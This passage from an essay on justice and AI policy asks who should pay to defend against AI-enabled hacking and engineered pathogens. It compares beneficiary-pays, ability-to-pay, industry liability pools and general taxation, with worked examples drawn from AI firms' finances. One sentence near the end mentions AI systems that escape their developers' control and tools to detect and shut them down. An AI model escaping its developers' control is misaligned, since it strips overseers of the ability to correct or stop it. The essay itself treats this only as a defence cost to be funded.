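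The closest AI parallel to the plumber is probably the unpaid work of software maintainers. If an AI firm sends them unchecked reports and they do the checking, the firm saves wages and the maintainers lose time. The argument is weaker where maintainers agreed to receive the reports, as the curl team did when it signed up for Anthropic's scanner. It also covers only a small part of defence costs, because someone who buys a firewall transfers nothing to an AI firm. The wrongful version could cover much more, but only if the firms breached a duty when they built or released their models.

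### Whether the principle is needed

Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, argues that the beneficiary-pays principle is implausible in general, not only for climate change, and that philosophers should reject it. He agrees that beneficiaries often ought to pay, but thinks other reasons usually explain why.

Barry and Kirby (2017) reply to him and other critics in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*. One rival explanation is luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck. On that view, the farmer with 400 kilos should help because he was lucky and the victim was not, so a farmer who grew an extra 200 kilos thanks to good rain would have just as much reason to help. Critics add that it is unfair to charge one lucky person and spare another merely because the first person's luck came from someone else's wrongdoing.

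Barry and Kirby respond with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to win promotion. Some men get ahead as a result, even if they neither caused the problem nor noticed it. Under luck egalitarianism, these men should give up their advantage, but the proceeds could go to anyone who had bad luck. Barry and Kirby think the proceeds should go to the women at the firm.

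The example is fairly convincing about who should receive the money, but less so about who should pay, because the women's strongest claim seems to be against the firm itself. Barry and Kirby don't claim to have given a positive argument for the principle. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the principle is defensible only as part of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares out benefits and burdens, and not as a way of correcting a wrong. If so, a beneficiary-pays charge on AI would be more like a tax than a damages claim.

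Critics also object that the principle conflicts with polluter-pays and ability-to-pay, and that nobody knows how to divide the cost when it does. Barry and Kirby accept that there is no precise answer. They cite a case of Huseby's in which one person carelessly causes an accident and another deliberately fails to prevent it, though she could have done so very easily. It's hard to say how much each owes, but few people would conclude that only one of the two reasons for owing can be valid.

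Clare Heyward (2021) raises a narrower doubt in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?* Heyward accepts that benefiting from injustice can create duties, but questions whether the principle is of any real use in the leading theories of climate justice. Some philosophers would charge beneficiaries only for what the polluters can't pay. Heyward finds this odd, because people who aren't entitled to a gain should give it up whether or not the polluters have paid.

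Heyward also criticises Page's 2012 argument, which gave beneficiaries the main role. Page objected to polluter-pays because environmental damage can't be traced to a particular state. But his defence of beneficiary-pays relied partly on a different loss, the chance for poorer countries to industrialise using cheap fossil fuels. Heyward replies that this loss is easy to trace, because each state's emissions record shows how much of the atmosphere's capacity it used up, so polluter-pays handles it just as well. She calls the result "double or quits", meaning that either beneficiary-pays deserves equal standing with polluter-pays, or a combination of polluter-pays and ability-to-pay makes it redundant.

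AI presents a similar choice. Suppose the firm from the earlier example, which caused 5 per cent of an added cost of $600 million, also received 20 per cent of all the gains from AI. It owes $30 million as a polluter. Charging it in proportion to its gains would raise the bill to $120 million, and the extra $90 million would need a justification other than the harm the firm caused. Beneficiary-pays makes a bigger difference for investors and suppliers, because polluter-pays may not cover them at all.

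### The world to compare with

How much a firm has gained depends on what its position would otherwise have been. Suppose a developer makes a $2 billion profit in a year. Nearly all of that is gain compared with never having built AI, but only $300 million is gain compared with releasing the same models and spending $300 million more on monitoring and safeguards.

Barry and Kirby discuss several such comparisons. Butt, for instance, compares the actual world with one in which the parties dealt with each other justly and by consent. He chooses this comparison because a badly exploited worker may still be better off than with no job, yet it would be strange to call the worker a beneficiary of the exploitation.

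For AI, Butt's comparison seems right because it isolates what the firm gained by leaving costs to other people. The resulting charge would usually be much smaller than headlines about AI profits suggest. Most of the $2 billion came from customers who wanted help with programming or writing, and the firm could have earned that money while causing less harm.

Butt's comparison has a weakness, though. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid, but Barry and Kirby still think it right to say they profited from it. An AI firm might similarly say it would have sold more if everyone had been more careful and the public trusted AI. Barry and Kirby would therefore also count someone as benefiting if a harmful process put them in a good position, even if a fairer process would have put them in a better one. This answers the firm's excuse but doesn't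 help calculate how much it should pay.

Caney's objection to the beneficiary-pays principle in the climate debate hardly matters for AI. He argued that people alive today can't have benefited from the industrial revolution, since without it different people would have been born. But nearly everyone who now gains from AI was alive before ChatGPT, so they would have existed without it.

### Who gains from AI

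The beneficiaries include at least the following groups, with a good deal of overlap between them:

- Developers, which earn revenue, attract investment and may gain a lasting lead over later competitors. This includes developers of open-weight models.
- Investors in AI companies, among them people whose pension funds hold the shares without their knowledge.
- Chipmakers, which sell processors for training and running models, whoever the developer is.
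- Cloud companies, which rent out the computers. Some also own part of a developer or build models themselves.
- Security vendors, which can sell more protection when customers expect more attacks.
- Businesses that use AI. A bank may save money on programming while spending more to keep intruders out.
- Consumers, who get cheap or free help and, if repairs outpace attacks, safer software.

Frontier firms are only a few of the beneficiaries of AI. The beneficiary-pays principle implies that a chipmaker with large profits from AI should pay more than a developer that loses money, and that a law firm that uses AI to halve its research costs should pay something too.

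Page's defence of fair exchange could limit the charge to developers and exempt a chipmaker even if it gained the most, which is a strange result for a principle based on gain. He thinks contractors who charged an oil company the market rate could often keep their earnings. A chipmaker could say the same, since it supplied good chips at a price the developer agreed to pay. Customers who pay for a chatbot could also use this defence.

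Page also thinks large corporations are better targets than households or small businesses, whose gains are too ordinary to single out. That is a sensible reason to leave out consumers, but not chipmakers and cloud companies, which are among the largest corporations in the world.

The best reason for charging only developers is convenience. A government could collect from a few companies, which could recover part of the money from customers through higher prices. Suppliers would share the cost only if developers bought less from them or bargained harder. Convenience is a reason to collect the money from developers, but it doesn't show that they owe more than other beneficiaries. The argument that developers, unlike chipmakers, chose to build the models relies on the polluter-pays principle, so beneficiary-pays alone can't justify a charge limited to frontier firms.

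### Gaining from the threat itself

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, observed in 2026 that Anthropic supplies both the threat and the main remedy. This position is uncomfortable, even though Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and other developers also contribute to the threat.

Making money from a disaster isn't always objectionable. Atkins imagines a builder who does well after a hurricane destroys much of his city, and thinks the builder owes the victims nothing. In Atkins's view, people who gain have a duty only when their gain came from someone's action that harmed or endangered others without their consent.

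Heyward ends her article by noting that almost everyone had overlooked beneficiaries who gain from climate change itself rather than from burning fuel. The one published discussion she found after writing it, Mintz-Woo and Leroux's *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?* (2021), divides such gains into passive and active ones. A winemaker gains passively if her grapes ripen better in the warmer weather, and actively if she plants vines somewhere that used to be too cold.

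They express the distinction with a formula. Let $\pi$ be profit, $C$ and $C'$ the old and new climates, and $a$ and $a'$ what the business does in each. Then

$$\pi(a',C')-\pi(a,C)=\underbrace{\pi(a',C')-\pi(a,C')}_{\text{active gain}}+\underbrace{\pi(a,C')-\pi(a,C)}_{\text{passive gain}}.$$

The same calculation works for a security vendor, with AI-assisted attacks in place of the new climate. Suppose the vendor made $100 million a year before these attacks. With the same products it would now make $130 million, because frightened customers buy more of them. It has also developed a tool that writes patches, so it makes $180 million. Its passive gain is $30 million and its active gain is $50 million.

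Mintz-Woo and Leroux think businesses should keep their active gains, because they have done something to earn them and because society needs people to develop remedies. An ordinary beneficiary-pays rule would take all the profit from someone who invented a cheap way to cope with heat, which would discourage such inventions. This is a serious objection to charging security vendors on everything they earn from AI-related fear.

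Passive gains are different, because the business would have acted the same way in any case. Mintz-Woo and Leroux argue that passive winners owe these gains to the emitters, provided that the emitters have fully compensated the victims. They reason that if people should pay for the harm their permissible activities do to others, they should also receive something for the good those activities do. If the emitters refuse to pay or no longer exist, the passive winners owe the victims instead. If the emitters are willing to pay but can't afford to, the winners' money first goes to compensating the victims, and the emitters receive whatever is left.

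Applied to AI, this would have the vendor pay its $30 million to AI developers once they had covered their share of the harm. Firefox users would also owe Anthropic something, since Mythos Preview made their browser safer without any effort from them. Both results seem wrong. The philosopher David Hume once received a bill for house repairs he hadn't ordered, and complained that a duty to pay would let tradesmen repair any house in Edinburgh and charge the owner. Butt tells this story and agrees that Hume should not have had a legal duty to pay. Likewise, a developer shouldn't be able to bill people for safety they didn't request. It seems fairer to count such benefits when calculating the added cost, where they already reduce what developers owe.

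Mintz-Woo and Leroux are more useful on remedies. They allow that one party can have several kinds of gain at once, so a firm like Anthropic could owe money for harm as a developer and still keep its profit from repairs. Suppose its share of the added cost is $50 million and it makes $30 million by selling scans that help customers respond. Paying for the harm would leave it $20 million worse off overall, whereas without a charge it would gain $30 million from a problem it helped to create. Charging for the harm matters most. Taking the $30 million as well would mostly give the firm a reason to sell fewer repairs. The case would be different if a firm exaggerated a threat to sell the remedy, because those profits would come from deceiving customers.

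If demand for Anthropic's products and the company's valuation rose after Glasswing, that would be weak evidence that Anthropic gained from the threat. Investors value a company on all the profits they expect it to make, and Glasswing also showed them that Claude had become better at programming. It brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity too, and general enthusiasm for AI companies can raise a valuation regardless of any threat from hackers.

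A better test is to imagine that Anthropic had built the same model but attackers could never obtain anything like it. Many customers would still have paid for scans, because bugs crash programs and human hackers already exploit them. Only the sales that would disappear then came from the new threat. One could estimate them by asking customers why they bought, or by checking whether Anthropic's sales of security tools grew faster than its other sales when attackers' tools improved. One would then have to subtract the cost of the free credits and the revenue Anthropic gave up by not selling Mythos Preview to the public.

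### Measuring the gain

Even if everyone agreed on who had gained, they could measure the gain in several ways. The charge would follow the same pattern as under polluter-pays, with each payer's gain $b_i$ in place of its contribution:

$$\text{charge}_i=\text{added cost}\times\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

As long as the total gain exceeds the added cost, nobody pays more than they gained. The table gives one year's AI figures for three invented companies that have to share an added cost of $1 billion, with each company's charge in brackets.

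| | Sales | Profit | Rise in company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20bn ($500m) | –$5bn ($0) | $120bn ($600m) |
| Chipmaker | $12bn ($300m) | $6bn ($750m) | $60bn ($300m) |
| Cloud company | $8bn ($200m) | $2bn ($250m) | $20bn ($100m) |

Sales are easy to audit, but they don't measure gain. The developer sold $20 billion of services but spent $25 billion providing them and building new models. Adding up sales across firms also counts some money twice, since part of what customers pay the developer goes to the chipmaker.

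Profit is closer to what people ordinarily mean by benefit, but a charge on profit would let the developer pay nothing while it spends heavily to win the market. That spending may be a loss or an investment that pays off many times over. Companies can also shift profits to other countries or other parts of the business.

Company value reflects that expected payoff, so the loss-making developer owes the most in the last column. But if the shares halve in value the following year, the developer will have paid for a gain that neither it nor its investors kept. Most of the increase in value also belongs to the shareholders, so charging them on their gains and the company on its value would count the same money twice.

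None of these figures includes what users gain. Suppose someone would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20. The $30 difference is a benefit to the user that appears in nobody's accounts. With 50 million such users, this benefit totals $18 billion a year, compared with $12 billion in subscriptions. Butt has argued that the law can't reliably enforce duties based on benefits, because outsiders can't tell how much someone values what they received. He is more optimistic about large groups, where some gains are plain to see. His worry applies strongly to chatbot users, but much less to companies, whose gains are mostly money.

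Profit averaged over several years is probably the least bad measure of a company's gain for sharing out defence costs. It allows for early losses and doesn't treat a high share price as cash. But it would still have to exclude profits unrelated to leaving costs to others, which accountants don't report separately.

### The Sanders bill and the Australian levy

Two recent proposals rest on the idea that those who gain from AI should share the proceeds. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (2026) includes a stock tax, and its premise is that everyone's work went into building AI. The Australian Academy of Science has proposed a 2.5 per cent levy. Neither Sanders nor the Academy designed these measures to pay for defence against AI-enabled attacks.

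Sanders's premise resembles a claim of unjust enrichment. AI companies trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, and now own something extremely valuable. But the loss in this argument is the use of people's work, not the cost of a cyberattack. If Barry and Kirby are right that beneficiaries owe the particular people at whose expense they gained, the money should go to everyone whose work the companies used. A fund for the general public fits that description fairly well, but a fund for hospital security does not. Open-source maintainers may have a claim on both grounds, since their code presumably helped teach the models to program and they now have to deal with the reports.

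A stock tax has the advantage of reaching companies that are worth a great deal but have yet to make a profit. For the developer in the table, a 2.5 per cent levy would raise $500 million if applied to sales, nothing if applied to profit and $3 billion if applied to the rise in company value, although the cost of defence would be the same in each case.

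## The ability-to-pay case for charging the richest firms

The ability-to-pay principle assigns costs to whoever can most easily pay them. That makes it a natural way to cover costs the other principles leave unpaid, such as the $9 million left from the earlier $10 million hack after Anthropic had paid its tenth.

### The Remainder

Caney concluded in 2005 that polluter-pays needs to work alongside other principles. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) argues for supplementing it with ability-to-pay, because polluter-pays has three limits. The first two, from his earlier article, are that some emitters are dead and others are too poor to pay. The third is that some warming may have natural causes, and a farmer facing drought needs protection whether or not people caused it. Caney calls the harm that polluter-pays therefore leaves uncovered the Remainder.

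With AI, the Remainder would include what is owed by hackers who hide or live abroad, by bankrupt developers, and by a student who published a hacking tool but owns almost nothing. Natural causes matter mainly with disease. A detection network also catches natural outbreaks, and Caney's reasoning about drought suggests that people have just as strong a claim to protection from these as from engineered ones. A polluter-pays charge on AI firms could never cover the cost of protection from natural outbreaks, because AI doesn't add that cost.

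Caney keeps the polluter-pays principle, so those who caused harm pay for it first, unless that would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy then cover what is left, which Caney calls the Remainder, with the wealthier owing more. States, companies and individuals can all have this duty, since all can hold wealth.

### Four objections and Caney's replies

The rich can complain that the Remainder isn't their fault. Caney replies that the same is true of everyone else who might end up paying. If the rich refuse, either poorer people pay or the victims bear the cost. In the hacking example, the $9 million would fall on the hacked company, its customers or taxpayers, none of whom carried out the hack. Caney thinks that people who can pay and still live very comfortably have the weakest complaint. This is a good reply, but it shows only that innocence doesn't excuse the rich,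 not how much more they should pay than people who are moderately well off.

Another objection is that the principle ignores history. Caney agrees that the past matters and revises the principle to account for it. He imagines two equally rich people, A, whose fortune came from heavy emissions, and B, whose fortune did not. Both can argue that taxing the rich slows economic growth and restricts their freedom, but only B can add that she acquired her money justly, so Caney would have A pay more. He doesn't specify a ratio, but if A owed twice as much as B, A would pay $6 million of the $9 million and B would pay $3 million.

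B may still wonder why she should pay anything. Caney compares her to someone at a table whose neighbour suddenly becomes seriously ill. That person should help if she is well placed to, even though she didn't cause the illness. He adds that the duty can be limited so that it is never too demanding. He also argues that harming people is wrong because it stops them pursuing their basic interests, which is equally a reason to help people who can't pursue them. The table example is most convincing for a short emergency. Defence costs recur every year, so the limit matters a great deal, and Caney doesn't say where it lies.

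Caney accepts the remaining objection and revises the principle again. If A's claim to her money is weak because it came from an injustice, it shouldn't matter whether that injustice was heavy emissions, the slave trade or the seizure of land from indigenous peoples. Under his final version, anyone whose wealth came from an injustice of any kind should pay more.

This version does not single out AI firms, because someone who made a mining fortune through bribery would owe just as much under Caney's rule. AI firms trained their models on other people's work, which may make some of their wealth unjust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. But people disagree about whether training on lawfully bought books wrongs their authors,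 and a firm that has compensated the people it wronged has a better claim to what remains.

### Paying before anyone knows the cause

Ability-to-pay suits spending that can't wait. A government that wants a pathogen detection network next year doesn't have to predict whose model a terrorist might use, or decide how much of the network is for AI-assisted attacks and how much for ordinary flu. It needs a price and a list of who is wealthy. If $w_i$ is the wealth of payer $i$, then the simplest version of the rule is

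$$\text{charge}_i=\text{bill}\times\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The sum includes only payers the government can charge, so the charges cover the whole bill. Under polluter-pays, the shares assigned to hackers and bankrupt firms went unpaid. Under ability-to-pay, if one payer goes bankrupt, the others pay more. They can't object that they are paying for someone else's contribution to the problem, because their shares never depended on how much they contributed to it.

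Caney points out a limit to this advantage. The ability-to-pay principle avoids causal questions when deciding who should pay, but deciding what to fund can still raise them. A government can fund sea walls without knowing who caused the sea to rise, but to prevent further warming it has to know what causes warming. Similarly, stockpiling vaccines requires little knowledge of AI, but choosing between safeguards on chatbots and checks on DNA orders requires some idea of how an attacker would obtain a pathogen.

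Caney rejects the suggestion that future generations should pay for climate change because they will probably be better off. He argues that prevention is cheaper than dealing with the damage afterwards, and that it is wrong to let people be harmed on the understanding that someone will compensate them. Both points would also apply if AI firms asked to pay for defence later, when they expect to be richer, because attackers could shut down a hospital as soon as next winter.

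### Why an AI firm and not an oil company

The ability-to-pay principle alone gives no reason to charge AI firms in particular. Saudi Aramco, JPMorgan Chase and the government of Norway could all fund a detection network, as could many billionaires with no connection to AI. An oil company and an AI firm with equal wealth would owe the same amount. Supporters of a charge on AI firms need further reasons, most likely the firms' unusual technical skills and their closeness to the problem.

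AI firms' technical skills support duties to provide early warnings, access to models and staff time, but having those skills doesn't mean the firms should pay for defence. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that AI firms are plausibly in the best position to find effective and cheap safety measures, because they have more knowledge and resources than regulators and can act faster. For example, only Anthropic could have given defenders early access to Mythos Preview. But suppose the person at Caney's table is a nurse, and a banker is sitting opposite. The nurse should give first aid, but that doesn't mean she should pay for the ambulance, which the banker can more easily afford. Likewise, a government could require AI firms to help and still pay for that help. The firms' skills also cover only part of what defence requires, since a company that is good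 at training models may know nothing about storing vaccines.

This argument is forward-looking, like ability-to-pay, but it is based on a firm's technical ability to help rather than its wealth. A security start-up with twenty excellent engineers and no profits would rank high on technical ability and near the bottom on wealth.

Closeness to the problem can mean several things:

- Frontier firms may notice new methods of attack before anyone else does. That is another form of technical capacity.
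- They built the models. That is a polluter-pays argument.
- They have a lot to lose. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On this reading, the firms should contribute because they gain from defence, which resembles beneficiary-pays.

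These reasons don't depend on how much money a firm has, so they aren't ability-to-pay arguments. If one of them justifies charging the AI industry, ability to pay can still help determine each firm's share of the cost.

### What the firms can afford

Even within the AI industry, it isn't obvious which firms are rich. Anthropic's finances became public this autumn, when it prepared to list its shares. Its prospectus, as reported by Financial Express, shows revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025, then revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. American rules require auditors to check the annual figures, but generally not the half-year ones. The net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a paper charge. Anthropic had raised some of its money through notes that convert into shares,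 and those notes rose in value with the company.

Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $0.6 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company doesn't seem to be burning cash, as its cash flow for the first half of the year was plus $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September and raised another $107.3 billion from investors in November. It has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

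OpenAI's figures come from press reports and leaked documents. Accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron show revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Together these imply spending of $34 billion, which is consistent with a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI burned about $3.7 billion in cash on revenue of $5.7 billion and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Its revenue has presumably grown since.

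The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 figures with the audited annual results of four larger companies that develop AI models or rent out the computers to run them. It gives operating losses for OpenAI and Anthropic and net profits for the other four. Microsoft's figures are for the year to June 2025. The last two columns divide a $1 billion bill among the six companies.

| | Revenue | Profit or loss | Charge by revenue | Charge by profit |
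|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717bn | $78bn | $442m | $210m |
| Alphabet | $403bn | $132bn | $249m | $355m |
| Microsoft | $282bn | $102bn | $174m | $274m |
| Meta | $201bn | $60bn | $124m | $161m |
| OpenAI | $13bn | –$21bn | $8m | $0 |
| Anthropic | $5bn | –$8bn | $3m | $0 |

Amazon would owe the most if the charge were based on revenue, and Alphabet would if it were based on profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most people have in mind when they talk about making AI firms pay, would together owe $11 million based on revenue and nothing based on profit.

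OpenAI would owe nearly three times as much as Anthropic if the charge were based on 2025 revenue, but Anthropic would owe more than three times as much as OpenAI if it were based on cash. For the cash comparison, we count the money Anthropic raised in November and assume that OpenAI's balance hasn't changed much since the spring.

Anthropic looks richer still when measured by company value, which is about $1.5 trillion at its offer price if every potential share is counted. A company can't spend its value directly, but it can raise cash by selling new shares. Even Meta, despite its profits, was aiming in October to raise up to $95 billion that way, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

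For an urgent one-off charge, the best measure is probably cash minus what the firm must pay out within a year, which would leave Anthropic with about $169 billion. For an annual charge, it again seems better to use profit averaged over several years.

A firm's wealth belongs to its shareholders. Amazon and Google, for example, each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so they would bear part of any charge on it. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz defend Sanders's stock tax, which follows their own proposal. One of their reasons is that it would fall mainly on shareholders, whom they see as most able to pay. Many shareholders are rich, but others are workers saving for a pension. If the principle is about sacrifice, the owners' wealth should matter more than the company's size.

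### Size thresholds and the AI Horizon Fund

Some laws and proposals apply only to large developers, which can resemble the ability-to-pay principle. Illinois's SB 315 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes safety duties for developers that train models using more than $10^{25}$ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

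These thresholds seem to have more to do with risk and convenience than with ability to pay. Anthropic's framework uses revenue and spending to identify very large developers, based on the company's understanding of what it takes to train a dangerous model. A high threshold presumably also spares small companies paperwork and gives inspectors fewer firms to visit. A test of ability to pay would consider profit or cash. OpenAI was far above the revenue threshold in 2025 but lost $20.9 billion. The safety duties don't increase with wealth either, since a developer with $600 million in revenue must test for the same risks as one with $60 billion. Fines are an exception, because Anthropic wants them to rise with a firm's global revenue. That could reflect ability to pay, but it could equally be meant to make fines large enough to deter big firms.

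A levy could turn the threshold into an ability-to-pay rule by exempting the first $500 million of each firm's revenue. At 1 per cent of revenue above that line, a firm with $600 million in revenue would pay $1 million, and one with $60 billion would pay $595 million. If firms above the line instead paid the levy on all their revenue, growing from $499 million to $501 million would cost a firm about $5 million, and some firms would try to stay just below the line.

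Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed something closer to a charge on wealth. His office's *AI for America* describes an AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund financed by leading AI companies, whose spending wouldn't need annual approval from Congress. The money would mainly go to training workers and improving energy and water infrastructure, not to defence against cyberattacks or pathogens.

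Kelly wants to tap the "enormous profits" of big AI companies but leaves the method open. His options include charges on large-scale use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, and on windfall revenue from AI. An advertising charge would fall heavily on Google and Meta, while a power charge would fall on whoever runs the data centres.

His reasons are also mixed. He argues that the companies benefiting most from AI should fund the public systems it relies on, which is a version of beneficiary-pays, and that companies which strain the electricity grid should make up for it, which is a version of polluter-pays. The mixture would matter if Congress wanted to spend the fund on hospital security, because straining the grid doesn't give a company a reason to pay for a hospital's firewall. Being able to afford the firewall does give it a reason, at least on Caney's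 view.

### Losses that no firm could cover

A catastrophe could cost more than any of these companies has. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash after its share sale, about $239 billion, would cover the damage from Katrina nearly twice but only 1.5 per cent of the cost of the pandemic. The combined 2025 profits of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would cover another 2.3 per cent.

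Insurance may not cover the shortfall. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses larger than insurers can pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

A rule that collects only after the harm gives a firm too little reason to prevent harms larger than its wealth. Suppose a firm has $240 billion, and each year there is a one in a thousand chance that its model causes a $16 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $16 billion a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $240 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion a year on removing the danger, even though that would prevent expected harm sixteen times as large. If the pandemic happened, the victims would recover 1.5 cents for every dollar they lost.

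Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible firm can't. He models this on the associations American states use to make insurers pay claims against failed insurers. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which would give firms a reason to watch one another. This isn't quite an ability-to-pay rule, because a rich but careful firm would owe less than a reckless one of the same size. The scheme would also cover attacks by anonymous hackers only if a court first held an AI firm liable.

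The pool might also be short of money when victims needed it. If an incident at one firm can damage the whole industry, as Anthropic told its investors, the firms covering the losses would be getting poorer as the claims came in. Collecting some of the money in advance would avoid this, and that money could fund detectors and patches that make a catastrophe less likely.

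## The case for general taxation and for charging owners of insecure systems

A government that wants detectors and patches in place before a catastrophe could pay for them from general taxes, as it does for flood barriers and fighter jets. It could also leave much of the cost with the companies that write or run insecure software. The two approaches are fairly compatible, since taxpayers would fund shared protection and owners would secure their own systems. Frontier firms would then owe nothing beyond their ordinary taxes.

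### Defence as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. For example, a network that spots a new virus in a city's sewage protects everyone who lives there, including people who refused to contribute. Taxation addresses this free-riding by making everyone contribute.

Warnings about new methods of attack and a repaired version of curl are also public goods. A bank's firewall mostly isn't one, because it mainly protects the bank. The public-good argument therefore supports spending taxes on shared defences, but not on a profitable bank's own security.

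It also leaves open whom the government should charge. Lighthouses are the textbook example of a public good, yet commercial ships calling at British ports pay for Britain's lighthouses through a special charge. A levy on AI firms would be as compulsory as income tax. Anyone who thinks taxpayers should pay instead must also argue that the defences have little to do with AI in particular.

That claim is strongest in biology, because natural outbreaks already require many of the same defences. In its June policy framework, Anthropic wrote that many of the measures it recommends are worth taking however AI develops. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) attributes many of today's biological dangers to causes independent of AI, such as globalisation and ecological change.

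Suppose a detection network costs $100 million a year and would prevent $150 million of losses from natural outbreaks and another $50 million from AI-assisted attacks. The savings from natural outbreaks alone would justify building it, so AI adds nothing to the cost and AI firms owe nothing for it.

Now suppose the natural losses are only $80 million. The network isn't worth its $100 million cost without AI, but it is once AI adds $50 million in losses. Charging AI firms the full $100 million would still be unfair, because the public would get $80 million of protection against natural disease for free. If taxpayers contribute that $80 million, AI firms owe $20 million, which is also the added cost. In practice, governments often neglect pandemic preparation between pandemics, so AI firms could fairly complain if they were charged for something taxpayers should have bought years ago.

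Patches also stop criminals who work without AI. Attacks by foreign governments are another reason for public funding, since protecting people from hostile states is one of the oldest uses of taxes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled over 200 nationally significant incidents last year, twice as many as the year before, and most were attacks by hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

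The same reasoning doesn't apply to every threat. Anthropic also wants society to be able to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, though it admits that plans for this are less mature. Nobody would need these tools to deal with natural disasters or ordinary burglars, so AI accounts for practically their whole cost.

### Curing the problem before settling the accounts

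Even people who think AI firms owe something might prefer to settle that debt separately from paying for defence. Posner and Weisbach, two law professors, made a similar argument about climate treaties in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*. They wanted a strong treaty and far more help for poor countries than anyone was seriously proposing. But they thought a treaty that also tried to redistribute wealth or make up for past wrongs would probably fail, leaving poor countries worse off than a simpler one would. They preferred to help those countries with cash. They also doubted that rich countries owed compensation at all, mainly because they rejected the idea that a whole nation can be responsible for wrongdoing.

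In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) later defended a stricter version, in which a treaty should be one that states join because they expect to gain. They accepted that this ruled out nearly all the major proposals.

For AI, the equivalent would be to pay for detectors and patches from taxes now and argue later about who caused what. Hospitals can't wait for patches through a long court fight like the one over New York's climate superfund law, which the state passed in December 2024 and is still defending.

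Other parts of the argument are weaker for AI. A climate treaty needs the consent of the big emitters, but a legislature can tax a company without its consent. It also makes more sense to hold a company responsible than a nation, because particular managers decided to build and sell its models.

In *Climate Justice*, a review of the book, Farber (2012) replied that Posner and Weisbach's case against redistributing through a treaty commits the "fallacy of the hypothetical alternative", which is to reject a useful measure because a better one might exist, without showing that anybody could carry out the better one. Posner and Weisbach concede that development aid is hard to make work, so large cash transfers weren't really available. Farber thinks better methods count against using a climate treaty only if they are politically feasible, or if there is evidence that the treaty would crowd them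 out. He adds that the danger of wrecking negotiations doesn't invalidate poor countries' claims, and that refusing to take those claims seriously could wreck negotiations too.

Farber's reply works well against the tax argument. If a legislature won't fund defence, the principle that taxpayers ought to pay doesn't help a hospital. Crowding out is a more serious worry. Suppose a levy raises $500 million for a security agency with a $2 billion budget. If the legislature then cuts its own contribution by $500 million, the country has no more defence than before. This might satisfy someone who cares only about fairness, since AI firms would now be paying a quarter of the bill, but it wouldn't fund any more patches.

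Farber also objects to the way economic analysis values losses. The loss of a film star's beach house might count for millions of dollars, and the loss of a Bangladeshi family's home for less than one per cent of that. A publicly funded cyber programme could make the same mistake by protecting a bank that might lose $50 million ahead of a rural clinic that might lose $200,000, even though the clinic's patients may have nowhere else to go.

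Bernstein (2015), another critic of Posner and Weisbach's book, notes in *Climate Change and Justice* that the American climate envoy Todd Stern took a position similar to theirs. That position was convenient for a country with large historical emissions, and it would be just as convenient for an AI firm. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

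When an attacker uses AI to find a flaw, neither the attacker nor the AI firm created it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a digital world already weakened by outdated systems, inconsistent patching and software that was insecure by design. On this view, the people who wrote the insecure code or never updated it should pay to fix it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a reason for this kind of rule in 1970. He thought that the law should often place the cost of accidents on the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", because that party then has an incentive to prevent them.

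Suppose 100 hospitals use the same records program, and a flaw in it exposes them to a combined $10 million in expected losses a year. For simplicity, only one party acts at a time. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Who acts | Cost of acting | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The software company secures its code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
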